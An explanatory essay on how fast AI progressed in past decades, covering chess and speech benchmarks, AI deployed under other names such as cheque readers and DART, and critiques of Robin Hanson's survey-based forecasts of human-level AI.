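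The results look less impressive next to human performance. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the lowest published error rates for machines and people. On strings of spoken digits, the best machine got 0.72 percent wrong and people got 0.009 percent wrong, so the machine made 80 times as many errors. On single letters of the alphabet, it made about three times as many, 5 percent compared with 1.6 percent. These comparisons favor the machines, because Lippmann took the best program for each test, and programs tuned for one kind of speech usually did worse on others.

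Progress from one year to the next could still be quick. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate in American government tests on broadcast news fell from 16.2 percent in 1997 to 13.5 percent in 1998. Conversation was much harder to transcribe. Grace cites a speech researcher who thought in 2012 that error rates for conversation were levelling off at 20 to 50 percent. But Microsoft reached 5.1 percent on a standard set of telephone conversations in 2017, matching professional transcribers, according to Sonix's *Automatic speech recognition*.

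We can't say how fast the accuracy of text-reading programs improved, because there is a history of what they could do but no long series of error rates. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that good programs for reading most printed and typewritten text appeared at the end of the 1980s, using descriptions of letter shapes written by people. Later programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. The Post Office was using similar programs to read handwriting on mail. Moravec matches each of these steps to an increase in computer speed.

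### What hardly moved

SHRDLU, a 1971 program that moved blocks on a simulated table, seemed to understand English. It could work out whether any object was larger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever it stood on. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that this was possible because its world was so simple. Terry Winograd wrote each verb as a separate piece of code that acted on the blocks. When asked to pick something up, SHRDLU could check its complete list of objects to find the one meant.

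Nobody can make such a list for ordinary conversation. To talk about a restaurant or a divorce, SHRDLU would have needed new verbs, new objects and a great deal of knowledge about how people behave, and with Winograd's method the only way to add these was to write more code. Researchers hoped his techniques would lead to programs that understood language more generally, but this did not happen.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose impressions Grace quotes, made the best attempt to put numbers on this improvement. In 1979, a single graduate student wrote FRUMP, a program that picked out facts from newspaper stories about earthquakes and a few other subjects and got about 40 percent of them right. Davis estimates that about 35 years later, the best such programs got around 65 percent. He stresses that the figures are not comparable, because FRUMP was a small demonstration, and he does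 not claim that it would have scored 40 percent on the later tests. The real improvement was therefore probably larger than 25 percentage points. Even so, his impression was that progress had been extremely slow in this narrow part of language understanding, which researchers had studied intensively for twenty years.

Davis thought that progress in language and vision commonly slows after early gains. A trivial rule often does fairly well. For example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. Moderate effort then brings a clear improvement, and a lot of data and statistical tuning brings a little more. After that, each further gain takes more work than the last.

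Doug Lenat's Cyc project tackled common sense directly, using a hand-written store of everyday knowledge. Lenat hoped the program would eventually invent its own rules of thumb. Cyc had the opposite problem to SHRDLU, since its subject was everything. Haigh thinks it fell short partly because nobody could build a single consistent body of knowledge on that scale. The rules were meant to let the program learn the rest by reading, which it never did, so counting Cyc's millions of rules would have overstated its progress.

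The evidence for robotic grasping is thinner, and it mostly concerns finding objects, which is only part of picking them up. Moravec describes demonstrations of "bin-picking", in which a robot has to find objects in a jumbled pile. They took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer, and he estimated that a practical speed would take about 10,000 MIPS. Researchers in the 1980s therefore had methods that could find the objects, but an hour per look into the bin was too slow for factory use.

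### How steady progress can look like none

Progress can look fast, slow or absent depending on what we measure. Grace gives the example of repeatedly doubling a chess program's speed. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its rating rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. Progress would therefore seem steady if we measured it by rating, but accelerating if we counted positions.

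Someone who cared only about beating the world champion would have seen almost no progress for thirty years. Suppose a program's rating starts at 800 in 1956 and rises 46 points every year, while the champion's stays at 2,800. The rating formula then gives the following results.

| Year | Program's rating | Expected share of points against the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 800 | 0.001% |
| 1966 | 1,260 | 0.01% |
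| 1976 | 1,720 | 0.2% |
| 1986 | 2,180 | 3% |
| 1996 | 2,640 | 28% |
| 2006 | 3,100 | 85% |

The program improves by the same amount every decade, but nearly all of the change in its results comes in the last two. At this rate, its score against the champion takes about 17 years to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. The real programs improved a little more slowly at the end, and according to AI Impacts, the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating in 2006.

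When one player is much stronger than another, the results of their games tell us almost nothing about the size of the gap. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes an overnight match between a strong program from the 1990s and a modern one. The old program lost all 1,000 games, and a much weaker one would have done the same. Similarly, Thompson and colleagues quote David Levy, a chess master, as saying that until 1977 he saw no point in playing a formal match against any program, because "none of them were good enough". According to the rating estimates, programs had already gained hundreds of points by then.

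People could misjudge how fast programs were improving, even when the programs had caught up with the best humans. A commentator quoted in the blog post *Chess* wrote that the top computers had caught up with the top grandmasters, but he was not convinced they would "zoom past" them, since the humans were improving just as fast. The blogger tended to agree. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Programs then needed a large handicap even against strong teenagers. But in the contests that Grace describes, the handicap was at most about seventeen stones, and programs were gaining roughly one stone a year, which suggested they would catch up within a few decades. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

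Usefulness can have thresholds too. Lippmann reported that many researchers expected speech recognition to become commonplace only once it was nearly as accurate as people in everyday conditions. If they were right, error rates could fall for decades before most people used it. Grace makes a similar point about translation, where going from 90 to 91 percent accuracy probably adds more usefulness than going from 30 to 31 percent.

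However, this argument shows only that progress may be hidden. It gives no reason to think that progress was hidden in any particular case. We know chess programs were improving in the 1960s because they also played weaker opponents, and those games gave them ratings. Nobody had a comparable scale for common sense. By 1995, Cyc may have made much of the slow progress it needed to succeed, or its method may have been incapable of succeeding. Its failure to understand newspapers fits both possibilities.

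### What the improving tasks had in common

Chess, Go, SAT and mixed integer programming have exact rules, and a computer can check the result. This let programmers try a change and keep it if it helped. The programs could also use more computing power simply by searching through more possibilities. Speech and text have no exact rules, but people can write down the right answer for a recording or a page. Researchers could then use large collections of these examples to train and test their programs.

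Open-ended conversation and common sense had no short list of rules for a program to search, and the methods of the time gave programs no practical way to learn them from examples. Researchers had to add knowledge by hand, so faster computers did little to help.

Having a way to measure progress was not enough by itself, since the fact-finding programs Davis described had standard tests and, in his view, still improved slowly. A task could also move from one group to the other. Speech had seemed to need human-like understanding until researchers found a statistical method that improved with more data. The same thing happened to vision in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Grace's study, published the next year, mentions that result but still concludes that gains in accuracy were diminishing steeply in many areas of machine learning. AI Impacts later added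 a note to her findings that progress in machine learning had been faster since.

So AI made considerable progress in the slow decades, but the tasks it improved at were a poor sample of what people can do. A forecaster who averages over the measured tasks will probably overestimate how fast the field was approaching human-level AI. One who looks only at conversation and common sense may miss methods that are improving on narrower tasks and could later spread to broader ones, as learning from examples did.

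## Counting the AI that was in use under other names

Tests of chess and speech programs leave out any AI that people used every day without noticing. In MIT Technology Review's interview *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's AI laboratory, called it a "stupid myth" that AI had failed and said "A.I. is everywhere around you every second of the day." His examples were the software that tunes a car's fuel injection, chooses a gate for an arriving plane, or guesses when someone is writing a letter in a Microsoft program, as well as the crowds of computer-generated characters in films and the opponents in video games.

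The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made much the same complaint in a 1991 Computerworld interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits. He said it was unfair to call AI a disappointment, because each time researchers master an area "it ceases to be considered AI". He pointed to machine vision, by then a $300 million business. He predicted that most software would be intelligent by the end of the 1990s, though people would not necessarily call it AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2006.

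If they were right, AI made more progress in the slow decades than the record shows, and a forecaster should add the missing achievements to the record before drawing conclusions. How much to add depends on which products really relied on AI and whether their methods brought machines any closer to human-level ability.

### Why working AI lost its name

Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this habit of no longer counting a technique as AI once it works. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, found it paradoxical that other fields absorb AI's successes while AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, observed that successful AI ideas tend to become separate disciplines. In Prospect's example, once handwriting recognition became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI.

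Critics sometimes have a good reason to stop counting an achievement as intelligence, though people who complain about the AI effect usually accuse them of moving the goalposts. Several founders of AI had thought great chess would require the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue won by fast search and could do nothing else. Its win showed that great chess doesn't require general intelligence, and anyone estimating the distance to human-level AI should take that into account. The AI effect misleads forecasters only if the record of AI progress omits the achievement itself.

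Researchers and companies also had practical reasons to avoid the name. *Between the Booms*, by Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how the AI label stopped attracting money and respect after the bust of the late 1980s. In the 1990s, vendors sold the basic idea behind expert systems as "business logic". Neural network researchers preferred to call their field machine learning, partly because of the stigma and partly because the AI associations still favoured logic and rules. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

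Because the field split in this way, attendance at its two general conferences leaves out much of its later recovery. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. By the time it had recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were spread across about a dozen specialised conferences, whereas two general ones had once dominated. The main neural network conference, which began in 1987, became much larger than the leading American AI meeting.

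Other researchers had never called their work AI. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) finds that AI and pattern recognition were already distinct, though overlapping, communities by the mid-1950s. Pattern recognition researchers were using the term "machine learning" by 1953, two years before anyone proposed the Dartmouth workshop. ARPA ran its speech recognition programme in the 1970s as AI, while IBM did not consider its own speech group to be doing AI.

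"AI under another name" may mean work that AI researchers renamed, or work by people outside the field that was later counted as AI. The difference matters for judging whether AI's sponsors got their money's worth. It matters less for forecasting what machines will be able to do, since a program's abilities don't depend on which field produced it. But the outside work also means that AI budgets and membership lists left out some of the people whose methods later proved most important.

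### A case that holds up: reading cheques

A product counts as hidden progress towards human-level AI if its methods came from AI research, it depended on those methods to do its job, and the methods also helped machines do other jobs. Machines that read handwritten cheques meet all three conditions.

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs began working on getting machines to read handwritten digits, which people write in many different ways. The US Postal Service wanted machines that could read ZIP codes and supplied examples, which Bell Labs used to train neural networks. After successful field trials, NCR used the technology in commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

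The cheque reader came from AI research only if that includes neural networks, an approach that most AI departments had abandoned. The Dartmouth proposal had listed "neuron nets" as a topic, so the idea was part of AI from the start, but AI textbooks had dropped it by the 1980s. Back-propagation, the method that revived it, works out how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to a wrong answer, then adjusts them all slightly. The famous 1986 paper on the method appeared in the journal Nature, and its first author, David Rumelhart, worked in psychology.

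The machine clearly depended on its neural network, which did the reading. Yann LeCun, one of the system's creators, developed convolutional networks, which learn which features of an image matter with less human guidance. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a deep convolutional network. Neural networks also improved speech transcription. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, took two students to Microsoft for a summer project on transcription. According to an account that Haigh quotes, within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

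This is much easier to see in hindsight. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite a brief rise in interest when the cheque readers appeared. Expert systems had once looked general too, since one "shell" could serve many fields, but people had to write new rules for each field, while a neural network could learn a new task from examples. An observer in 1996 could have noticed that advantage but could not have known it would hold for much harder tasks.

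### A case that does not: DART

The most impressive claim about AI in use concerns DART (the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), which helped the US military plan transport for the 1990–91 Gulf War. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) states that DART alone "reportedly" more than offset everything ARPA had spent on AI research in thirty years.

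The claim grew as people repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce Department but leaves out "reportedly", and extends the claim from ARPA's spending to all US government investment in AI. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, says the agency claimed that AI planners saved more money during the war than anyone had "ever invested over decades into AI research".

None of the three gives a figure for the savings. The funding tables in the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* show that the agency's basic AI research and its Strategic Computing Initiative together cost about $610 million between 1984 and 1988 alone, so DART would have had to save more than that within months of its arrival.

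DART's builders made more modest claims. *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* (1991), by Bates, Ellard and colleagues, credits DART with reducing routine plan analysis from three days to one, citing a personal communication. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN, one of the contractors, repeats the figure. It dates the first installation to August 1990 and describes DART as assisting with "portions" of the operation, while the Commerce Department credited it with solving the whole logistical problem. Faster analysis may have led to better use of ships and aircraft, which would be worth far more than the planners' time. But without an estimate of that benefit, there is no good reason to believe the larger claim.

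DART came out of an AI programme, since ARPA wanted a quick demonstration of what AI planning methods could do for the military. It is much less clear that DART depended on those methods. Bates and colleagues wrote that "the heart of the system is a relational database", which was ordinary technology that Oracle and others were selling to businesses. A human planner retrieved an existing plan, changed the units, ports or ships, and then used DART to simulate the result and check whether everything would arrive on time.

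SOCAP, a program that could generate high-level plans itself, appeared in a separate demonstration in early 1992, after the war. DART also fails the last condition because its methods gave machines no wider abilities. We can fairly count it as a useful result of AI funding, but we can learn very little from it about progress towards human-level AI.

### Other products in use

The table gives the date and scale of five products, including the two above.

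| Product | In use | Scale | What did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | from 1990 | parts of one military deployment | database and simulator, with human planners |
| News indexing at Reuters | by 1994 | almost 700 categories; over $1.25 million saved in one year | program that sorted stories by subject |
| Cheque reading | from 1996 | built into NCR's commercial machines | neural network |
| Dictation on home computers | from 1997 | more than 75,000 copies sold that year | statistics of sounds and word sequences |
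| Robot vacuum cleaners | early 2000s | millions | direct reactions to surroundings |

The case for counting dictation software as AI is nearly as strong as the case for counting cheque readers. James and Janet Baker developed their statistical approach to speech recognition in ARPA's speech programme at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. In July 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, launched a program that transcribed continuous speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. As the National Academies acknowledge, the mathematics came largely from engineers and statisticians outside AI. But AI's sponsors paid for much of the work, the product could not have functioned without it, and learning from large amounts of text later proved useful far beyond dictation.

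The vacuum cleaners came from iRobot, a company that Brooks and his students founded. Earlier robots built a detailed model of a room before planning a route through it. Brooks thought that insects managed well enough with tiny brains, and that robots should respond directly to what was around them. iRobot sold millions of machines that worked this way, but they did not lead to robots that could do housework in general.

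### How the list gets too long

Some defenders of AI claimed much more. The Commerce Department credited AI research of the 1960s and 1970s with windows on computer screens, spreadsheets, e-mail and spell-checkers. Menzies lists the mouse, the laser printer and the personal computer among the spin-offs of AI laboratories. Those laboratories employed many gifted programmers, and much of ARPA's money for AI came as part of larger computing programmes. It is therefore not surprising that people near AI research also invented things like the mouse, which isn't AI because it does nothing that people need intelligence to do.

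Some of the spin-offs did come from AI research. John McCarthy developed the programming language Lisp because existing languages were awkward for writing programs that reason. Lisp required automatic memory management, which influenced many later languages, including Java. This influence is relevant to whether AI research was worth its cost, but not to how close machines had come to human abilities.

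Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, calls AI a "fuzzy term used to market specific technologies". Listing products is therefore unlikely to settle the argument, because defenders can count almost any working software as AI and critics can exclude any program they understand. Brooks's list has this problem. It counts every video-game opponent as AI, even though one that follows a few simple rules is of very little use for forecasting.

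Attempts to measure the market have the same weakness. The Commerce Department estimated that North America accounted for about $600 million of a $900 million world market for AI systems in 1993. Its figures for expert systems, neural networks, language systems and fuzzy logic, a control method used in washing machines and camcorders, add up to $564 million. That seems to leave little for machine vision, which Kurzweil had valued at $300 million two years earlier. Unless most of those sales were overseas, he and the department must have been using very different definitions.

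The department also estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, used AI "to varying degrees". A firm with a single scheduling program would count as much in that figure as one that had rebuilt its factories around AI. For the same reason, surveys that ask only whether a company uses AI are still hard to interpret.

The AI label has since become an advantage. TechRadar notes that people now apply it to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and rarely think of image recognition or recommendation systems as AI. A count of AI in 2026 can therefore miss older techniques that work well and include ordinary software sold as AI to benefit from the boom.

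### What widespread use says about ability

Brooks was right that AI had not failed as a field. Even a strict list includes products that people bought and relied on, and such products kept appearing while AI was out of fashion. The Commerce Department found that the revenue of specialist AI vendors more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, roughly the years of the second AI winter. But four publicly traded vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million over the same period, so investors had good reason to be disappointed.

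The evidence from products is a much weaker answer to Robin Hanson's argument that human-level AI is far away because AI covered little of the distance in twenty years. Kurzweil himself said in 1991 that AI systems "become idiots again" outside their area of expertise. If a bank owned a cheque reader, a dictation program and a fraud detector, none of them could learn another job from an instruction manual. Kurzweil expected researchers to broaden these abilities by combining systems, but having many narrow systems did not achieve that.

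Growth in use also doesn't measure how fast AI's abilities were improving. A program can gain a million users without getting any better, because computers have become cheaper. Companies also look for jobs that avoid AI's weaknesses. Brooks explained in 2002 that robots still could not recognise objects in general, so "the trick" was to find places, such as oil wells, where they didn't need to. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he wrote that nearly every successful deployment either had a person somewhere in the loop or did little harm when it failed. If so, growth in deployments may partly reflect companies getting better at finding jobs where AI's weaknesses matter less.

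This is a reason for caution about optimistic forecasts, but the same interview shows that pessimistic ones can also be wrong. Brooks said of general object recognition that he didn't think "anyone has a clue", and that it was waiting for an Einstein, or three, with a different way of thinking. Ten years later AlexNet won its contest, which was a large step, although sorting photographs was only part of what Brooks had in mind. AlexNet used a type of neural network that was already being used to read cheques when he spoke. Brooks headed a leading AI laboratory and argued that people overlooked the AI around them, but he overlooked this network, the most important example.

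### How long useful AI takes to spread

People often adopt a technology many years after researchers show it can work, so the AI in use at any time is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. ARPA's speech programme began in 1971, 26 years before Dragon's program for continuous speech went on sale. Slow hardware caused part of the delay. When the Bakers worked at IBM in the late 1970s, a large computer took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. They didn't see until late 1993 that desktop machines would soon be fast enough.

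Customers also caused delays that better algorithms could not remove. The Commerce Department reported that a company adopting AI might have to train its staff and sometimes reorganise the whole business, which managers often did not want to do. In 1980 most corporate computing consisted of accounting and payroll on central mainframes, so an AI program had little to connect to.

The delay can be much shorter when the equipment is already in place. After neural networks worked well for speech recognition, one of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which quickly deployed it on Android phones. When Apple added the voice assistant Siri to the iPhone in 2011, data centres did the difficult computing, so users did not need a more powerful device. A company can now improve a chatbot for all its users without them needing new devices either. But reorganising a hospital or a factory around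 AI is still slow, and AI systems must become more reliable before they can be used in jobs where mistakes are dangerous.

AI's abilities can therefore improve quickly even while it spreads slowly through the economy. The time businesses need to adopt AI matters for forecasting when it will replace most workers, but not for forecasting when a system will first be able to do their work. Limited use of AI in today's workplaces may therefore be poor evidence that this ability is still far away.

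## Extrapolating the past rate in a straight line

Chess ratings and error rates cover only a few abilities, and sales figures measure how many people use AI. To estimate the rate of progress in the rest of the field, Hanson relied on researchers' judgement. From 2012 to 2017, he asked people who had typically spent twenty years in a subfield of AI what share of the gap to human level the subfield had closed in that time. Many also told him whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

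Dividing the years elapsed by the fraction of the distance covered gives the total time. If a subfield covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, with 380 to go. If it covered 10 percent, the whole distance takes 200 years, with 180 to go. Small differences between low answers change the forecast greatly, and an answer of 1 percent instead of 5 percent adds 1,600 years.

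Hanson started with his own area, the use of probability in AI. He thought progress there had even slowed over thirty years, because a 1988 book by Judea Pearl had been such a big advance. The table shows the answers he collected and the straight-line forecast for each, counted from the year of the answer.

| Year | Respondent and subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years to go |
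|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson, probability methods | 5–10% | none | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | none | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, language processing | 20% | not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | past human level before the period began | not given | none |
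| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden, no particular subfield | 5% | not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
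| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

Most answers fall between 5 and 10 percent, but the outliers show how loosely people understood the question. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz said programs had matched people at it twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had covered only a tenth of the distance. Perhaps she was including the work of deciding what the conditions are. Meese studies human vision, so he may have been judging how well scientists understand it rather than how well machines see.

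Hanson wanted people to judge each subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years before, because defining subfields in hindsight would favor the ones that succeeded. Someone looking back from 2026 could name "large language models" as a subfield and report enormous progress, but researchers only treat them as a subfield because they worked.

This rule leaves out methods that were not yet established, so a survey that follows it will be slow to reflect a new method that is about to overtake the older ones. None of Hanson's respondents gave neural networks as their subfield, although banks had been using them to read cheques since the 1990s and AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest in the year he began asking.

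### Why other researchers implied much shorter times

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied the same calculation to the answers Hanson collected and to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents to the 2016 survey said how long they had worked in their subfield and how much of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts calculated a date for human-level AI from each person's answers and took the median as its estimate.

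| Group | People | Median years to go, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The figure of 372 years looks more precise than it is. It is based on a single answer of 5 percent from 2012, which implies 380 years, minus the eight that had passed by 2020. If the middle respondent had said 6 percent, the result would have been about 305 years.

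Experience explains part of the gap between 36 and 372 years. Hanson asked only people with long careers, and the median in the 2016 survey rises to 142 years when AI Impacts includes only respondents with similarly long careers. The choice of subfields probably explains some of the rest, since the 2016 survey did not cover analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. Chance could also account for much of the gap, since one group had eight people and the other about fifteen.

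AI Impacts suggests two possible reasons why experienced researchers' answers imply later dates. Most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers had seen only the fast years. The 2016 survey supports this, as 67 percent of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Alternatively, newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

Recent acceleration can't be the whole explanation. A veteran in 2016 had seen the same recent years as a newcomer to the same subfield, and earlier years too, so the veteran should have reported a larger share. The medians suggest that this didn't happen. An answer of 15 percent would produce the 24-year median for someone with 5 years' experience and the 142-year median for someone with 25. Those lengths of experience are guesses at what was typical, but if they are about right, people gave much the same share however long they had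 been working, and dividing their years of experience by that share produced longer forecasts for people with longer careers. Some of them may just have picked a number that sounded modest. Hanson's respondents could have done the same, and his survey can't rule this out because he asked nearly all of them about the same twenty years.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers who were asked directly for a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while the shares Hanson collected implied centuries. She suggested that Hanson may have happened to ask people in slow subfields, that people may have tended to agree with him in conversation, or that people who are asked for a date may be too optimistic, as they are about their own projects. She also allowed that both questions might be too hard for the answers to mean anything.

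The 2016 survey included both questions, and the median for each was 36 years from 2020. So Hanson's choice of respondents probably contributed more to the conflict than the way he asked them.

Hanson still prefers his own question. In the AI Impacts interview, he argued that people think abstractly about "AI in general" and overlook the messy details, while someone who has worked on one set of problems for twenty years remembers every obstacle that remains. He pointed out that researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything, and the two are hard to reconcile. This is a good reason to distrust the direct answers, but it doesn't show that the shares are any better, because researchers can remember the obstacles without knowing how soon a new method will remove them.

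### What another 372 years would mean for computing power

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, made the best-known objection to the 372-year figure. Over the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents looked back on, the compute available for AI grew about a thousandfold. A forecaster who extends their rate of progress assumes that the conditions behind it will continue, including the growth in compute.

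If compute grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it grows about 10⁵⁶ times in 372 years. Xu and Shulman calculated more carefully and got a lower figure. The cost of a given amount of compute had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and at that rate it becomes 10⁴⁸ times cheaper over 372 years. If the world economy also grows 3.5 percent a year, the budget for the largest project becomes about 10⁵ times bigger. Together, these give 10⁵³ times more compute. They left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have raised the figure.

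At the time, the largest training runs, such as the one for the language model GPT-3, took about 10²³ calculations. The straight-line extrapolation therefore implies that people would still not have human-level AI when they could do nearly 10⁷⁶ calculations in one run. That is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human beings, and more than ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth.

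Xu and Shulman concluded that the straight line must be wrong, and that progress toward human-level AI should speed up as compute and other inputs build up. Most experts would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's time had passed, and the human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as theirs. If AI is similar, the last part of the distance could take far less time than the first.

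The objection is weaker against shorter forecasts. For the 142-year median, the same method gives about 10⁴³ calculations, which Xu still considers extremely high but more open to argument. For forecasts of a few decades, a straight line may even overestimate future progress if progress depends on compute. Those forecasters had recently seen the compute used for the largest models grow tenfold a year, and nobody can pay for thirty years of that growth.

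A defender of the straight line can reply that compute may not be what holds AI back. If nobody knows how to build a human-level system, faster computers won't produce one, and 10⁵³ is only how much extra compute would be available while researchers looked for the right idea. This may well justify a forecast of several decades, but it is hard to believe that it justifies one of 372 years. Chess had a similar shortage of ideas, since desktop computers in 1994 were fast enough to play at the champion's level but nobody could yet write the program. That shortage lasted years, not centuries. With enough compute, researchers would also need fewer ideas, because they could search for a working design by trial and error on a larger scale than evolution did.

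A straight-line extrapolation also fits poorly with Hanson's other views. He has argued that better algorithms come mostly from better hardware, because faster computers let researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing power to test. He also measures the remaining distance by economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries is about twenty doublings. If the economy began to double every month, he would expect those twenty doublings, and the AI research that goes with them, to take less than two years.

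Hanson's estimate of centuries depends on inputs to AI research growing at about the same rate as they did between 1992 and 2012. If they grow faster, his own reasoning implies an earlier date. Moravec's claim that AI programs gained almost no computing power before 1990 suggests that estimates based on earlier decades need a similar correction.

### What a percentage of the distance measures

Nobody has defined a unit for the distance to human-level AI, so each of Hanson's respondents had to imagine a scale, and the forecast depends heavily on which one. Xu gives the example of a dollar that grows by 10 percent a year. It takes about 241 years to become $10 billion, and it reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the way, after 217 years. Someone who drew a straight line at that point would expect reaching $10 billion to take 2,174 years in total rather than 241.

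Chess shows that extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes right. Suppose a program is rated 800 in 1956 and gains 46 points a year, while the world champion stays at 2,800. By 1976 the program is rated 1,720 and has closed 46 percent of the gap. Extending that rate in a straight line puts the program level with the champion in 1999, two years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Suppose a forecaster in 1976 instead measures the same program by the share of points it could expect to win against the champion. An equal player would win 50 percent, and the program would win about 0.2 percent, so it is 0.4 percent of the way there. At that rate, catching up would take about 5,000 years from the start. The two forecasts use the same program and the same method, and differ only in the scale.

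If experts judge progress by how impressive a system seems compared with a person, their scale may be more like the second, and the share covered could grow by a steady percentage each year. Growing from 5 percent to 100 percent is a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a field's progress toward human level doubles every ten years. A field that had covered 5 percent of the distance in 2012 would reach human level after about 43 years, in 2055, while the straight line reaches it in 2392. In 2022 the straight line is at 7.5 percent and the doubling curve at 10 percent, a difference no survey of impressions could detect. By 2052 the straight line is at 15 percent and the doubling curve at 80 percent.

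There is no evidence that the doubling time is ten years, and if each doubling took twenty, the wait would be twice as long. There was also some evidence in 2012 against any curve of this kind. If the share covered doubles every decade, the second decade adds more than the first, but Hanson's early respondents said they had noticed no acceleration. Grace suggests that people may use different scales for the two questions and not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration, though nobody had tested this. In 2012, the growth in compute was a better reason to choose the curve over the line than the survey answers, which alone gave forecasters no strong reason to do so.

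### How the estimates look in 2026

We can't check the percentages directly because there is still no scale for measuring them. But we can calculate how far each subfield would have got by 2026 at its old rate, and judge whether that is believable.

A straight-line extrapolation isn't believable for language. In 2016 Kautz said the field had come 10 percent of the way in twenty years, which would put it at 15 percent in 2026. Cardie's more generous estimate from 2013 would put it at 33 percent. The computer scientist Peter Norvig told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, but that programs still had far to go in answering deeper questions. Language models now answer such questions routinely. By about 2023 it was already getting hard to think of a task testing only language on which the best models did clearly worse than people, so even Cardie's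 line is probably far too low.

Extrapolated in a straight line, Mitchell's 5 percent for analogy in 2012 becomes 8.5 percent in 2026. Mitchell had worked on Copycat, a program that solved puzzles about strings of letters, such as what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. In an informal trial around 2023, an OpenAI language model got nine out of ten such puzzles right. The test was small, and the model may have seen similar puzzles in its training data. Analogical reasoning also includes much more than letter puzzles, such as noticing that a legal dispute resembles an older one. Still, a gain of 3.5 percentage points looks much too small, since language models also use comparisons sensibly in ordinary conversation.

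The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at a 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short, simple videos. Human judges decided that 26.7 percent of its sentences were true and that 7.9 percent described something important in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem was. If such programs had started from zero in 1992 and improved at a constant rate, 45 percent of their sentences would be true in 2026. General-purpose models can now describe ordinary videos in whole paragraphs, and most of what they write is correct, though they still make mistakes, especially about the order of events and small details.

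The old estimate has held up best for robotic grasping, although not well. Dollar's answer of under 1 percent in 2014 extrapolates to less than 1.6 percent in 2026. Robots can now pick up many kinds of objects in warehouses and factories, where people have arranged the work to suit them, and neural networks have helped them grasp unfamiliar objects. It is hard to argue that this progress covers only half a percent of the distance, but no robot can reliably clear a stranger's kitchen table as a person would. Dollar had also told Hanson that progress was speeding up, so a straight line does not fairly represent his view.

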